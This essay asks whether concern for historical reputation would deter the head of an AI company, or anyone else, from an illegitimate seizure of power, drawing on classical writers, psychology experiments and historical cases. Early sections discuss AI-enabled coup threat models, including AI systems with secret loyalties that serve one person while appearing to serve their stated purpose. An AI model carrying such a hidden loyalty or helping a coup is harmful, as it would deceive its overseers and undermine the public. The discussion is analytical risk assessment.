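# Concern for historical reputation as a deterrent to illegitimate seizure of power

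## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

An illegitimate seizure of power means taking control of a state, or gaining comparable power, by force, fraud or secrecy and outside the accepted rules. A usurper is anyone who does this, whether or not later generations call them one. Since antiquity, political writers have hoped that concern for reputation might restrain would-be usurpers, who would expect later generations to condemn them. The same hope now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people doubt that the head of a leading AI company would use the technology to take over a country, because they suppose that such a person wants to be remembered as a benefactor and knows that historians tend to condemn tyrants.

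The argument rests on legacy concern, meaning a person's concern now about how others will judge them later, including after death. This concern differs from the fear of prison, revenge or a ruined company because winning lets a usurper escape all of those, but later generations might still condemn the usurper.

### Why the question now includes AI company leaders

Until recently, a company's chief executive could not overthrow a government, because seizing a state takes helpers, so there was little reason to ask whether one would. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, described how coups work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Officers take over in a military coup, while in an executive coup a sitting head of state strips away the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing constrains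 them.

For military coups, Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters therefore need to make all of them expect the coup to succeed, which is why they have long captured radio stations and announced victory. A tenth of an army can prevail over the rest if the rest believe the coup has already succeeded. That belief can also weaken later. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where military rulers handed power back after discontent had spread through the parts of society whose cooperation they needed.

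Executive coups also need people's cooperation. Would-be autocrats have to offer their supporters an ideology and a justification, and officials with ethical standards may balk at the worst orders. Davidson told AXRP that a US president would find it very hard to get active help from the armed forces, whose members are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another.

AI could remove the need for all these people. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage one, along with heads of state and military officials. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy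 and cyber offence. A workforce of such systems could obey one person. It could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve its stated purpose. Or a few executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, also argues that a plotter would need fewer people, and its example is a hypothetical AI company executive with a few trusted researchers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

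The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gives its team's guesses in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. They range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems do not take over first. The team adds that the figure would be higher if it included small groups as well as individuals. The tenfold spread within one team suggests that the guesses rest on little firm evidence. Davidson declined to give a number for the chance that a tiny group seizes the United States, but would not confidently put it below 1%.

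The AI Futures Project's accompanying scenario needs several things to be true at once. Developers must have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, while outsiders still cannot reliably check what those goals are. One company must have a commanding lead, and its chief executive must be power-hungry and take the opportunity when it comes. The project leaves readers to decide how dubious that last assumption is. The argument from reputation, if persuasive, is a reason to doubt it.

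### Would they want to?

Rob Wiblin, podcast host at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, put a broader form of this doubt to Davidson. By Davidson's count, there were some 400 attempted coups worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, and more than 200 succeeded. Yet Wiblin could not remember the last serious attempt in the United States, or any attempt in Britain. He suggested that people in such countries do not grow up admiring violence, and that their societies do not accept naked grabs for power. So it may be psychologically implausible that someone from business or ordinary politics would want to take a country by force.

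Davidson thought the point had some validity but did not find it fully convincing. His first answer was that people rarely contemplate what cannot succeed. Someone with no chance of seizing power gains nothing by thinking about it and takes a risk, since people reveal what they are thinking and others may notice. If AI creates a real chance, thinking about it becomes useful, and more people will do so. He also thinks that power tends to grow in small steps, so there may be no single moment of decision until very late. Forethought uses the same psychology to argue for safeguards, since leaders may never consider seizing power unless a clear opportunity arises.

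This is a strong reply to the historical record. If nobody in a stable democracy could have carried out a coup, the lack of attempts is poor evidence about how many people would have tried with good odds. The reply is weaker against doubts that have some other basis. If a usurper would still face a heavy penalty after winning, better odds would not remove it, and a person might see the opportunity and decline it. The social disapproval that Wiblin had in mind is probably not a penalty of this kind, because a ruler whose army and workforce consist of machines can ignore or silence the people who disapprove. Disapproval by posterity looks like a better candidate, because future people seem to be out of the ruler's reach.

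The legacy argument comes up as a passing remark, but nobody in the literature on AI appears to have spelled out its premises. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised several further objections with Davidson, including whistleblowers, foreign intervention and rival AI systems, but none concerned posterity. He did allow that the few people with a chance to seize power might decide not to, but he counted this as getting lucky. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a long profile of the problem, sets out five arguments against working on it, including that power might stay distributed by default and that efforts to prevent concentration might backfire. A leader's wish for a good name is not among the five. A fair test of the legacy argument therefore has to begin by building the best version available from old materials.

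### Three older sources

The Roman historian Tacitus wrote the *Annals* in the early second century about the emperors of the first. At 3.65 he explains that he reports only those senators' motions that were conspicuous for excellence or notorious for infamy. He considers it history's highest function to keep the memory of good deeds alive and to use "the reprobation of posterity as a terror to evil words and deeds". A historian can only record what the dead did, but the living read that record and can expect the same treatment.

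A handout for a Cambridge seminar, Clare Hall's *Publius Cornelius Tacitus on ‘History’s outstanding function’* (2024), prints this passage beside the preface of the earlier historian Livy, who also recommends history as a source of examples to imitate and to avoid. Livy's bad examples are shameful "in the conception and shameful in the result", so his reader learns partly that wrongdoing turns out badly. Tacitus only needs his reader to fear history's verdict, however well the deed turned out for the doer, which is what an argument about successful usurpers requires.

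Still, Tacitus is stating a purpose, and he names nobody whom the fear restrained. He goes on to write that the age was so corrupted by flattery that every former consul, most of the former praetors and many lesser senators competed to propose shameful motions. These were educated men in a city with a long tradition of writing history, but pleasing the emperor Tiberius, who was present, seems to have mattered more to them than how posterity would judge them.

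Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, went further and claimed an effect. In *Teng Wen Gong II* (3B9), he says that ministers were murdering their sovereigns and sons their fathers, and that Confucius was alarmed and composed the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a chronicle whose contents were properly a sovereign's business. When it was complete, in James Legge's translation, "rebellious ministers and villainous sons were struck with terror". Of the three sources, this one comes closest to the present subject, because a minister who kills his king is plainly a usurper. The remark about the sovereign's business also suggests that a book mattered because no king was strong enough to punish the killers of kings, which left a scholar to condemn them in writing.

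The passage is weak evidence. Mencius is defending himself against a reputation for being argumentative by placing himself in a line of sages whose words and deeds restored order, so he has a strong reason to rate the power of words highly. He also says that afterwards sage kings failed to appear and the princes of the states gave free rein to their lusts, so if the chronicle did frighten usurpers, it did not bring lasting order.

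Machiavelli makes the fullest argument in his sixteenth-century *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*. In chapter I.10, he argues that founders of republics and kingdoms deserve praise and founders of tyrannies deserve shame. He thinks everyone can tell the two apart when judging other people. Yet when their own chance comes, nearly all men are deceived "by a false good or a false glory" and end up in the blameworthy group, without seeing how much fame, honour and security they are giving up. He thinks reading history would correct this mistake. A private citizen who knew ancient history would rather live as Scipio, the general who beat Hannibal and remained a citizen, than as Caesar. A prince would rather be Timoleon than Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, because Timoleon had no less authority and held it more safely.

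Machiavelli supports this with a count. Of the twenty-six emperors from Caesar to Maximinus, he says, sixteen were murdered, and a few of those were good men. But the count is evidence about safety, and it would not deter a ruler who could make himself safe. His closing claim does concern legacy. He says that one road leads to security in life and glory after death, and the other to constant anxiety and then "eternal infamy". In his examples insecurity and infamy went together, but they may not always, and an argument about reputation has to rely on infamy alone.

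Caesar is the obvious objection, because he destroyed a republic and became one of the most admired men in history. Machiavelli replies that the praise is no evidence of what writers really thought of him. They "were corrupted by his fortune" and intimidated by an empire that ruled for centuries under his name and did not let them speak freely. Machiavelli infers their real opinion from what they wrote about Catiline, who plotted to seize Rome and failed. He argues that Caesar deserves more blame than Catiline, because Caesar carried out what Catiline only intended. He adds that the writers, who could not censure Caesar, gave high praise to Brutus, who killed him.

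This ingenious argument rescues the claim that free judges condemn usurpers, but it requires Machiavelli to concede that a usurper who wins, and whose successors last, can distort what is written about him for a very long time. An ambitious reader might conclude from the chapter that Catiline's mistake was to lose. The trial scene that Tacitus wrote for the historian Cremutius Cordus in *The Annals* raises the same difficulty. Cordus, accused of treason under Tiberius after praising Brutus and his fellow assassin Cassius, told the court, "To every man posterity gives his due honour". Wisse, in *Remembering Cremutius Cordus*, notes that scholars have long read the episode as a comment on a historian's freedom of speech under a repressive regime. Cordus may have been right about posterity in the long run, but he said this while on trial for treason.

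### The argument and its conditions

These materials support a fairly strong argument. The head of a leading AI company already has money, fame and influence, and a place in history is one of the few large things left to gain. Anyone who takes over a state by force or deceit will be remembered as a usurper. Victory does not prevent this, because the people who will judge him are not yet born, owe him nothing and have no reason to fear him. Restraint earns the sort of praise that Scipio earned. A leader who sees this clearly will conclude that even a successful seizure would leave him worse off.

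Unlike most proposed safeguards, this one doesn't depend on courts, auditors or colleagues. Its drawback is that it depends entirely on what the leader expects posterity to think, whether or not that expectation is correct. Machiavelli himself thought that nearly everyone in this position misjudges what posterity will think.

For the argument to work, five things must be true of the leader at the moment of decision:

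1. He cares how later generations will judge him. Someone who values only what he will live to experience has no legacy concern for the argument to work on.
2. He expects people to find out what he did. Singh's plotter announces the coup over the radio because its success depends on everyone knowing. A seizure that relies on secret loyalties in AI systems might never need an announcement.
3. He expects those who find out to condemn it. He may instead believe in vindication by outcome, the idea that good results will lead later judges to excuse the way he took power.
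4. He expects the judges to be free. If he or his heirs have control of the record, meaning the power to decide which evidence about the past survives and how people tell it, he can look forward to the treatment that Caesar got.
5. He minds the condemnation more than he wants the power, once he has allowed for how likely each of them is.

All five conditions are necessary. A leader may care intensely about his reputation and still seize power because he is sure that nobody will ever know, or that everyone will thank him. Observing that powerful people are vain about their legacies therefore supports only the first condition.

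### A simple model

The conditions fit into a short formula, which treats the decision as a weighing of expected gains against expected losses. A leader attempts a seizure when

pB − (1 − p)F − L[ps + (1 − p)f] > R

The left side is the value of trying, which is the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the ordinary losses from failure times the chance of failing, minus the expected pain of condemnation. The right side is what the leader gets by holding back. All the quantities are his own estimates. The values below are invented and serve only to show how the parts interact.

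| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.5 |
| B | value of power to the leader | 100 |
| F | cost of failure apart from reputation, such as prison and ruin | 50 |
| s | chance that posterity condemns him after a success | 0.6 |
| f | chance that posterity condemns him after a failure | 0.9 |
| R | value of being remembered for restraint | 10 |
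| L | how much he minds condemnation | to be found |

If L is zero, so that reputation for a usurper's acts doesn't count, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. This is more than 10, so he goes ahead. His overall chance of condemnation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, so with L included the attempt is worth 25 − 0.75L. If L exceeds 20, this falls below 10 and he holds back.

Twenty is a fifth of the value that this leader puts on power. The fifth condition is therefore less demanding than it sounds, because he can value ruling a country more than a good name and still be deterred. At even odds, the risk of prison already offsets much of the expected gain from seizing power, so a moderate concern for legacy is enough to dissuade him.

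The second, third and fourth conditions (knowledge, condemnation and freedom) all affect s. For posterity to condemn a successful usurper, people have to learn what happened, disapprove of it and be free to say so. The value of s is roughly the product of those three probabilities, so it will be small if any one of them is small. R also depends on knowledge, because posterity can praise a leader for restraint only if it knows that he had the chance to seize power and refused it. A chief executive who quietly drops a private plan for a takeover would get no such praise.

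In the formula, condemnation is the only cost that remains if the seizure succeeds. Suppose a leader in the example has an L of 20. If he fails, he loses 50 through prison and ruin and another 18 through expected condemnation, so most of the penalty would remain even if he cared nothing for his reputation. With these numbers, a leader who thinks his chance of success is 40% or lower would not attempt a seizure even with L at zero, because the ordinary costs of failure are enough to deter him. If the leader with an L of 20 succeeds, he faces no prison or ruin, only condemnation of 12 against a prize of 100.

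The argument therefore adds most where the attempt succeeds. As success becomes certain, F and f drop out, and the leader holds back only if Ls is at least B − R. With the same invented numbers, L would have to be at least 150, which is more than the value he puts on power.

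## Do leaders care how they will be remembered?

Even a usurper who dies in power may care during his life what later historians will think of him. Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who lived through the civil wars of the 1640s, gave a reason in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Difference of Manners* (available online from Standard Ebooks). He accepted that the dead get nothing from earthly praise, because the joys of heaven swallow it up or the torments of hell extinguish it. But he thought the desire for fame after death still made sense, because people enjoy the prospect while they are alive. They have "a present delight therein, from the foresight of it", and they also enjoy imagining the good that their fame may do their descendants.

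Hobbes wrote about praise, but blame should work the same way. A person who imagines future readers calling him a tyrant feels bad now, and L in the model above stands for this present feeling. Someone who never imagines those readers feels nothing. The feeling also depends on who the imagined readers are. Hobbes says that the desire for praise leads people to please those "whose judgment they value", and that we despise praise from anyone we despise. An executive who thinks that historians don't understand technology might hardly mind what they write, but still care a lot about the opinion of future engineers.

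Hobbes thought that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", and that kings who are secure at home and abroad find something new to want. Some want fame from fresh conquests, others want ease and pleasure, and others want to be flattered for their skill in some art. So by his account only some secure rulers care about fame, and those who do may seek it in war.

The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic who ruled from 161 to 180, thought the desire to be remembered was foolish. In the fourth book of his *Meditations*, a set of notes to himself, he points out that everyone who remembers a dead man will soon die too, and so will the people after them, until no one remembers him. Even if the memory lasted for ever, he adds, it would be nothing to the dead man. In the eighth book he remarks that future people will be just like those who are so hard to bear now.

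Hobbes could have agreed with most of this, since he never claimed that the dead feel anything. He and Marcus differ over whether the living have good reason to enjoy the thought of fame. Deterrence doesn't depend on who is right, because a leader who fears posterity's judgment strongly enough will hold back whether or not the fear is reasonable. But an ambitious person who followed Marcus's advice about fame and ignored the Stoic teaching on justice would have one less reason not to seize power.

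### Experiments with volunteers

Psychologists have tried to find out how much ordinary people would give up for a good name. Vonasch, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) reported four studies in *Death Before Dishonor*, beginning with World Values Survey answers from about 156,000 people in, by their count, 100 countries. Respondents rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to behave properly and avoid "anything people would say is wrong". The average was 4.44, compared with 4.02 for being very successful and 3.14 for being rich. Of the other values compared, only living in secure surroundings scored higher, at 4.60. The comparison did not include power over others, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they want to be rich.

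The team then asked people to choose between a bad reputation and some other terrible cost. All the choices were imaginary.

| Cost they could accept | Reputation they could avoid | Respondents | Chose the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year in jail, after which nobody considers them a criminal | The community labels them a criminal for ever | 118 online workers | 40% |
| Amputation of the dominant hand | A swastika tattoo on the face, which they may never explain | 166 students | 70% |
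| Immediate death | Life into their nineties while everyone wrongly believes they abuse children | 115 online workers | 53% |
| Immediate death, with fond memories afterwards | Life into their nineties in high esteem, then false and lasting rumours that they abused children | The same 115 | 30% |

The last row matters most here because the bad reputation begins only after death. Taken literally, it means three in ten of these people would rather lose the rest of their lives than be remembered as vile. For such a person, L might well be large enough to rule out seizing power even if success were guaranteed.

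It would be a mistake to take these answers literally, because respondents did not have to act on them, and Vonasch and colleagues warn that people are not always good at predicting what they would do. The question also made the infamy certain, whereas a usurper can hope to escape it, and it used an accusation that almost everyone finds repulsive. Some respondents may have chosen death to spare their families the disgrace. Most respondents, 70%, chose a long life with a ruined name. With only 115 people, the true share choosing death could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 39%.

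To observe real behaviour, the researchers told 123 undergraduates in a laboratory at Florida State University that the university was investigating hidden racism among its students. Each student then took a rigged computer test, which gave some a score of 97, described on a chart as extremely racist, and others a harmless 31. The researchers said they would email each student's name and score to the whole university unless the student agreed to hold a hand in a container of live worms for a minute. Among students with the bad score, 30.4% chose the worms, compared with 3.9% of the others, in an analysis that left out Black students. The effect size, d, which expresses the gap between the groups in standard deviations, was 0.76. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

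A further experiment, with 88 students, replaced the worms with painfully cold water. The researchers registered its design in advance, which limits their freedom to select favorable results afterwards. Of those with the bad score, 62.8% chose the pain, compared with 8.9% of the rest (d = 1.37). They kept their hands in the water for an average of 64 seconds.

So people will endure some discomfort to protect their reputations, but in the laboratory it lasted only about a minute, and the threat was to a living student's standing among classmates. Many participants doubted that the university would send the email or that it would hurt them, so the researchers are probably right that the worm experiment understates the effect. Vonasch told PsyPost that the studies dealt only with not appearing immoral, and that people also care whether others think them intelligent, rich or brave. A would-be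 ruler might care much more about being remembered as great than about being remembered as moral.

In *How Will I Be Remembered*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) ran an experiment to test whether thinking about one's legacy makes people more generous towards the environment. In a pilot study of 245 online volunteers, they measured how much each person cared about leaving a legacy, then offered them a chance to give part of a possible $10 bonus to a tree-planting charity. The quarter who cared most gave $3.41 on average, and the quarter who cared least gave $1.75. This is only a correlation, and people who care about future generations may be generous for other reasons.

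They then randomly divided 312 new volunteers into two groups. One group first spent about six and a half minutes writing a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The other group wrote nothing. The essay writers gave $3.34 of the bonus and the others $2.31, a small to medium effect (d = 0.34). The essay writers also scored slightly higher on a short legacy questionnaire at the end.

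The result fits Hobbes's idea that the feeling depends on picturing the future, since all that changed was what people had just been thinking about. But the instructions asked people to consider how they would have a positive impact on others, so the essay may have put them in a generous mood that had little to do with fame. A reflective essay on another subject might have done the same, and the researchers didn't test one. Their statistical check gave only weak support for the idea that a stronger concern for legacy explained the larger gifts.

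No independent team seems to have run a direct replication of either paper. That is normal for the field. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) say in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that nobody knows whether the findings would replicate for more than 95% of psychological findings. There is some reason to doubt the essay result in particular, because student groups in six countries repeated a related experiment with 3,774 people and found no evidence that a story that stirs the desire for status leads to greener choices. The cold-water result looks more reliable because the effect was large and followed a similar result with worms, though both came from the same team at the same university.

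### From volunteers to rulers

These experiments are good evidence that concern for reputation is not rare and need not stop at death. They are much weaker evidence about the few people who could take over a state. Anyone who runs a very large company, for example, has lived through years of public criticism. Perhaps he got that far because disapproval bothers him less than it bothers most people, or perhaps because he craves admiration. We can't tell which from studies of undergraduates and online workers, and the two possibilities imply very different values of L.

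The volunteers also never had to choose between a good name and power. A usurper may be able to silence his critics or change the record, while the volunteers could not silence their classmates or rewrite the email. He may also sincerely believe that he is saving his country, whereas the volunteers had no doubt about how others would see a person with a score of 97.

Vonasch and colleagues argue that most people who care a great deal about their reputation but still disgrace themselves either fail to foresee the damage or fail to control themselves. They cite Gary Hart, an American presidential candidate who dared reporters to catch him misbehaving, and whose campaign ended when they did. Several students in the laboratory thought they could talk their way out of looking racist, or that nobody would pay attention to the email. The same optimism would weaken deterrence in a leader by lowering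 his estimate of s, the chance of condemnation after a success.

Zaval and colleagues report follow-up experiments suggesting that thinking about legacy may change people's behaviour only if they feel some personal control over the future. Few people feel more of that control than a head of government or the head of a leading AI company, so concern for legacy may be more relevant to rulers than to the volunteers in experiments. The experiments don't show how leaders would use their control.

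### Heads of government

It is hard to find research on whether concern for their legacy changes what presidents and prime ministers do, and such research would be hard to carry out. If a president behaves differently in his final term, when voters can no longer punish him, he may be thinking of his legacy. But he may also be protecting his party, preparing for a career after office or working with less bargaining power than before. Leaders' own explanations don't help much either, because a politician who wants a good place in history has good reason to say that he isn't thinking about it.

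The best-known remark on the subject comes from George W. Bush, who ordered the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In CBS News' *Woodward Shares War Secrets*, the journalist Bob Woodward recalls asking Bush, at the end of an Oval Office interview on 11 December 2003, how history was likely to judge the war. Bush shrugged, put out his hands as if to show how far off that was, and said, "History, we don't know. We'll all be dead." In Frontline's *The Iraq War Decision*, Woodward quotes him as saying "we won't know" instead of "we don't know". Both versions rest on Woodward's memory of a conversation held on the way to the door, but they agree in substance.

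Other remarks by Bush make it doubtful that he meant this answer literally. In an earlier interview he had told Woodward, unprompted, that his decision to go to war was "the story of the 21st Century", which suggests he had some interest in his place in history. His later answer may have meant only that nobody could know the verdict yet, or he may have wanted to avoid an awkward question. A leader who did mean it literally would share Marcus Aurelius's view and fail the first condition of the legacy argument.

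Bush seemed ready to accept unpopularity in his own time. RUSI's *Plan of Attack*, a review of Woodward's book from a British defence institute, recounts that Woodward asked him about a report that he would accept serving only one term because of the war. Bush said that this was exactly his attitude. He also told Woodward that he had no doubt about the decision. A leader who feels so sure of being right has little reason to fear a later judgment, however much he cares about it, and an outside observer cannot tell his confidence from indifference. A single quotation can therefore establish little about L. Bush was also an elected president making a decision about war, so the episode is not evidence of whether he would have broken the rules to gain power.

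### Heads of AI companies

The legacy argument is now supposed to reassure us about the leaders of AI companies, but they have said very little about their own legacies. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) collects public remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. None of the five says in these remarks how he wants to be remembered.

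Hassabis said that the people leading AI development carry a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much", and that society needs to consider what bodies should govern the technology. Amodei said that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risks losing control of AI and building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. These remarks suggest that both men see their choices as historically important, but someone can believe that and worry only about the consequences, not about how he will be remembered.

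Zuckerberg, who has elsewhere expressed admiration for the Roman emperor Augustus, spoke about power more directly. He said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and that spreading it fairly equally is the best way to keep it from getting out of control. If he meant it, the statement is some evidence of restraint. It was also a defence of his company's policy, at the time, of releasing models for others to use and modify.

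Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that history would see the period as "the beginning of a golden age of innovation", and that the biggest risk could be missing out. He was predicting praise for a whole industry whose products his company sells.

In Pillay's article, the comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, comes from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark refers to a scene in the 2023 film about Oppenheimer where the military takes the bomb away from the scientists, and he thinks some chief executives are beginning to feel a similar loss of control over their creation. The comparison may seem more promising because people often remember Oppenheimer as troubled by what he had made, but Tegmark's point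 is about builders who lose power over a technology, which is nearly the opposite of a builder who uses it to take power over everyone else.

Such statements don't reliably show that a leader cares about posterity, because sounding responsible helps a company hire staff and reassure regulators whether or not its leader cares. A leader planning a takeover would have even more reason to sound responsible. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Pillay that there is often a gap between the idealism of public statements and the business logic behind decisions. The statements are good evidence that these leaders care what people think of them now, but the legacy argument depends on their also caring what people will think later.

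Private remarks are better evidence, and a lawsuit has made some public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its largest early donor, sued the company for abandoning its non-profit purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had once talked about perhaps passing control of OpenAI to his children. OpenAI had already claimed in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk spoke in 2017 of his children controlling advanced AI, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. These claims come from Musk's opponents in court. If they are accurate, they show an interest in what lasts after death, but not necessarily in being remembered well, since later generations could still hate a person who left power to his children and built a city.

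### Brockman's notes

The most revealing private document is a set of notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president. In the autumn of 2017, the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company that could raise more money. Talks with Musk broke down, according to OpenAI because the others refused to give him full control. Musk then wanted Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to commit to the non-profit. Brockman wrote the notes on 6 November, while considering what to do.

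OpenAI has published long extracts from what Brockman wrote. He said they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He could not see them making the change "without a very nasty fight", and he imagined how Musk would describe it: "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Further on, he wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that Musk was "really not an idiot".

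Musk and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from the notes. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted some of these lines when she refused to decide the case for OpenAI before trial. She held that one could read the notes as suggesting that Brockman intended to deceive, according to her order as reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). OpenAI answers that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's terms and never accepted them, because they felt it would be deceptive to accept and later create a for-profit without him. The trial did not settle the point. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found in May, without ruling on the merits, that Musk had sued too late.

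Whichever side is right, the notes are unusually good evidence of motive, because Brockman wasn't writing them for the public. The word "correctly" shows that he was worried about an accusation he expected to be true, which is the kind of worry the legacy argument depends on. But he imagined the accusation coming from a living rival with money and lawyers, and the published extracts don't mention later generations. He also mixes the moral objection with the fight and with Musk's intelligence, so it isn't possible to say how much each influenced him.

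The extracts also include Brockman's record of a call two months earlier, in which Musk himself discussed moving away from a pure non-profit. Musk said it was absolutely vital that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He treated reputation as a matter of how to present the plan while going ahead with it. Brockman's notes show him doing something similar, though more scrupulously. He ruled out a promise that might turn into a lie, then drafted a vaguer statement about watching how fundraising went.

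OpenAI says that the founders then kept trying to work with Musk, partly because they thought pushing him out would be wrong, and that he supported their plan to raise billions when he left in February 2018. The company is now a for-profit corporation controlled by a non-profit. Brockman's concern about how the story would sound clearly affected what he was willing to promise, but there is less evidence that it changed what he and his colleagues later built.

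## Has concern for reputation stopped people who could have seized power?

Someone who might have taken over a country but held back is a better test of the legacy argument than Greg Brockman, who was only deciding what to promise a co-founder. George Washington and Simón Bolívar are the obvious candidates because both were victorious generals who wrote about glory or posterity while they still commanded armies.

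### Washington in 1783

By March 1783 the American war of independence was nearly over. The army's officers, camped around Newburgh, New York, had gone unpaid for months and suspected that Congress would send them home without the pensions it had promised. An anonymous writer, whom historians identify as Major John Armstrong, urged them to stop asking politely and threaten Congress. In his appeal, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address*, he proposed that they keep their weapons if peace came, and that they withdraw to the wilderness and leave the country undefended if the war went on. Nobody knows how far the officers would have gone, but the encyclopedia entry *Newburgh Addresses* mentions rumours of a march on Philadelphia, where Congress sat, to seize power.

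Washington learned of this on 10 March, the day before the officers planned to meet. He called his own meeting for 15 March and appeared at it without warning. In his speech, *George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*, he condemned the anonymous summons as "subversive of all order and discipline" and asked the officers to trust Congress. He ended the speech by telling them that if they behaved with dignity, later generations would say that without this day the world would never have seen how perfect human nature can be. Then he put on spectacles to read out a letter from a congressman, remarking that he had grown grey and was going blind in his country's service. Some of the men wept, and after he left the officers voted to stand by Congress.

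Washington appealed to posterity to head off a possible coup, and no coup happened. Major Samuel Shaw, who was in the room, thought the remark about the spectacles moved the officers more than any carefully prepared speech could have. The speech is better evidence of what Washington thought would persuade other people than of what persuaded him. In a letter to Alexander Hamilton, then a member of Congress, he gave a different reason for stepping in, the danger of civil war. He wrote that he had to rescue the officers "from plunging themselves into a gulf of civil horror".

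There is other evidence that Washington cared about the record. In May 1782 Colonel Lewis Nicola sent him a paper suggesting that America might do better with a king, clearly meaning Washington. Washington replied the same day that nothing in the war had pained him more. He had two aides certify that the copy he kept matched the letter they had sealed and sent. He didn't need a certificate to turn Nicola down, so he probably wanted to be able to prove it later. From 1781 he also had clerks copy his wartime papers into bound volumes, and when they finished he wrote that posterity would not think the labour wasted.

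On 23 December 1783, Washington returned his commission to Congress in Annapolis and went home to his farm. The painter Benjamin West later recalled that when George III heard Washington planned to do this, he said it would make Washington the greatest man in the world.

The historian Douglass Adair built a general theory on behaviour of this kind. In *Fame and the Founding Fathers* (1974), he argued that love of fame, which Hamilton called "the ruling passion of the noblest minds", moved many leaders of the American founding. According to The New York Review of Books, Adair was trying to connect two rival accounts of the Revolution, one based on self-interest and the other on ideas. The desire for fame was self-interested, but these men also believed that posterity's regard was the real test of a person's worth, so selfish ambition could lead them to serve the public. *The Noblest Minds*,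 a later book of essays, tests the theory on seven founders, including Washington, and finds a more complex picture.

Adair's theory fits Washington well, but it doesn't show that the desire for fame by itself restrains anyone. Adair used the English philosopher Francis Bacon's ranking of fame, which put founders of states at the top and included Caesar among them. A young officer who loved fame and took Bacon seriously could have concluded that seizing power would bring it. Washington's desire for fame was safe because he and the people whose praise he wanted believed that a republic's general should give his power back.

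Washington may also have held that belief firmly enough to act on it without reward. He had taken orders from an often incompetent Congress for eight years. He was also 51 and tired, and had seen his home only briefly since 1775.

An attempt by Washington to seize power would probably have failed. British troops captured Philadelphia in 1777 and held it for about nine months without getting much closer to ruling the country. When a few hundred mutinous soldiers surrounded Congress there in June 1783, Congress moved to Princeton. The thirteen states had their own governments and militias, and most of the unpaid army wanted to go home. Most of it had done so by December, so Washington had few soldiers left when he resigned his commission.

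This last explanation most weakens the case as evidence. In the model above, someone who puts his chance of success below 40% holds back even if he cares nothing for his reputation. Washington's chance may well have been lower than that. He clearly cared about posterity, which probably strengthened a decision he would have made anyway.

### Bolívar's two decisions

Simón Bolívar, who led the armies that freed much of northern South America from Spain, came closer than Washington to writing that he refused power to protect his legacy. In early 1826 he was president of Gran Colombia, which covered roughly today's Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama. José Antonio Páez, the most powerful general in Venezuela, urged him to take a crown as Napoleon had. Bolívar refused in a letter of 6 March, included in Fundación MAPFRE's selection of his writings. He wrote that he was not Napoleon and did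 not wish to be, and that he did not want to imitate Caesar, still less Iturbide, a general who had made himself emperor of Mexico and was later executed by firing squad. He considered such examples unworthy of his glory. He wrote that the title of Liberator was higher than any that human pride had ever received, and that he could not degrade it.

Bolívar's letter refusing a throne is unusually direct evidence, because he had a real opportunity, a powerful man was encouraging him, and he gave his reputation as a reason for saying no. But he gave practical reasons in the same letter. He thought a throne would frighten people and that Colombians of colour would expect to lose their rights to a new aristocracy. He also recommended to Páez the constitution he was drafting for Bolivia, which had most features of a monarchy without the name, since the president would serve for life and choose his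 own successor.

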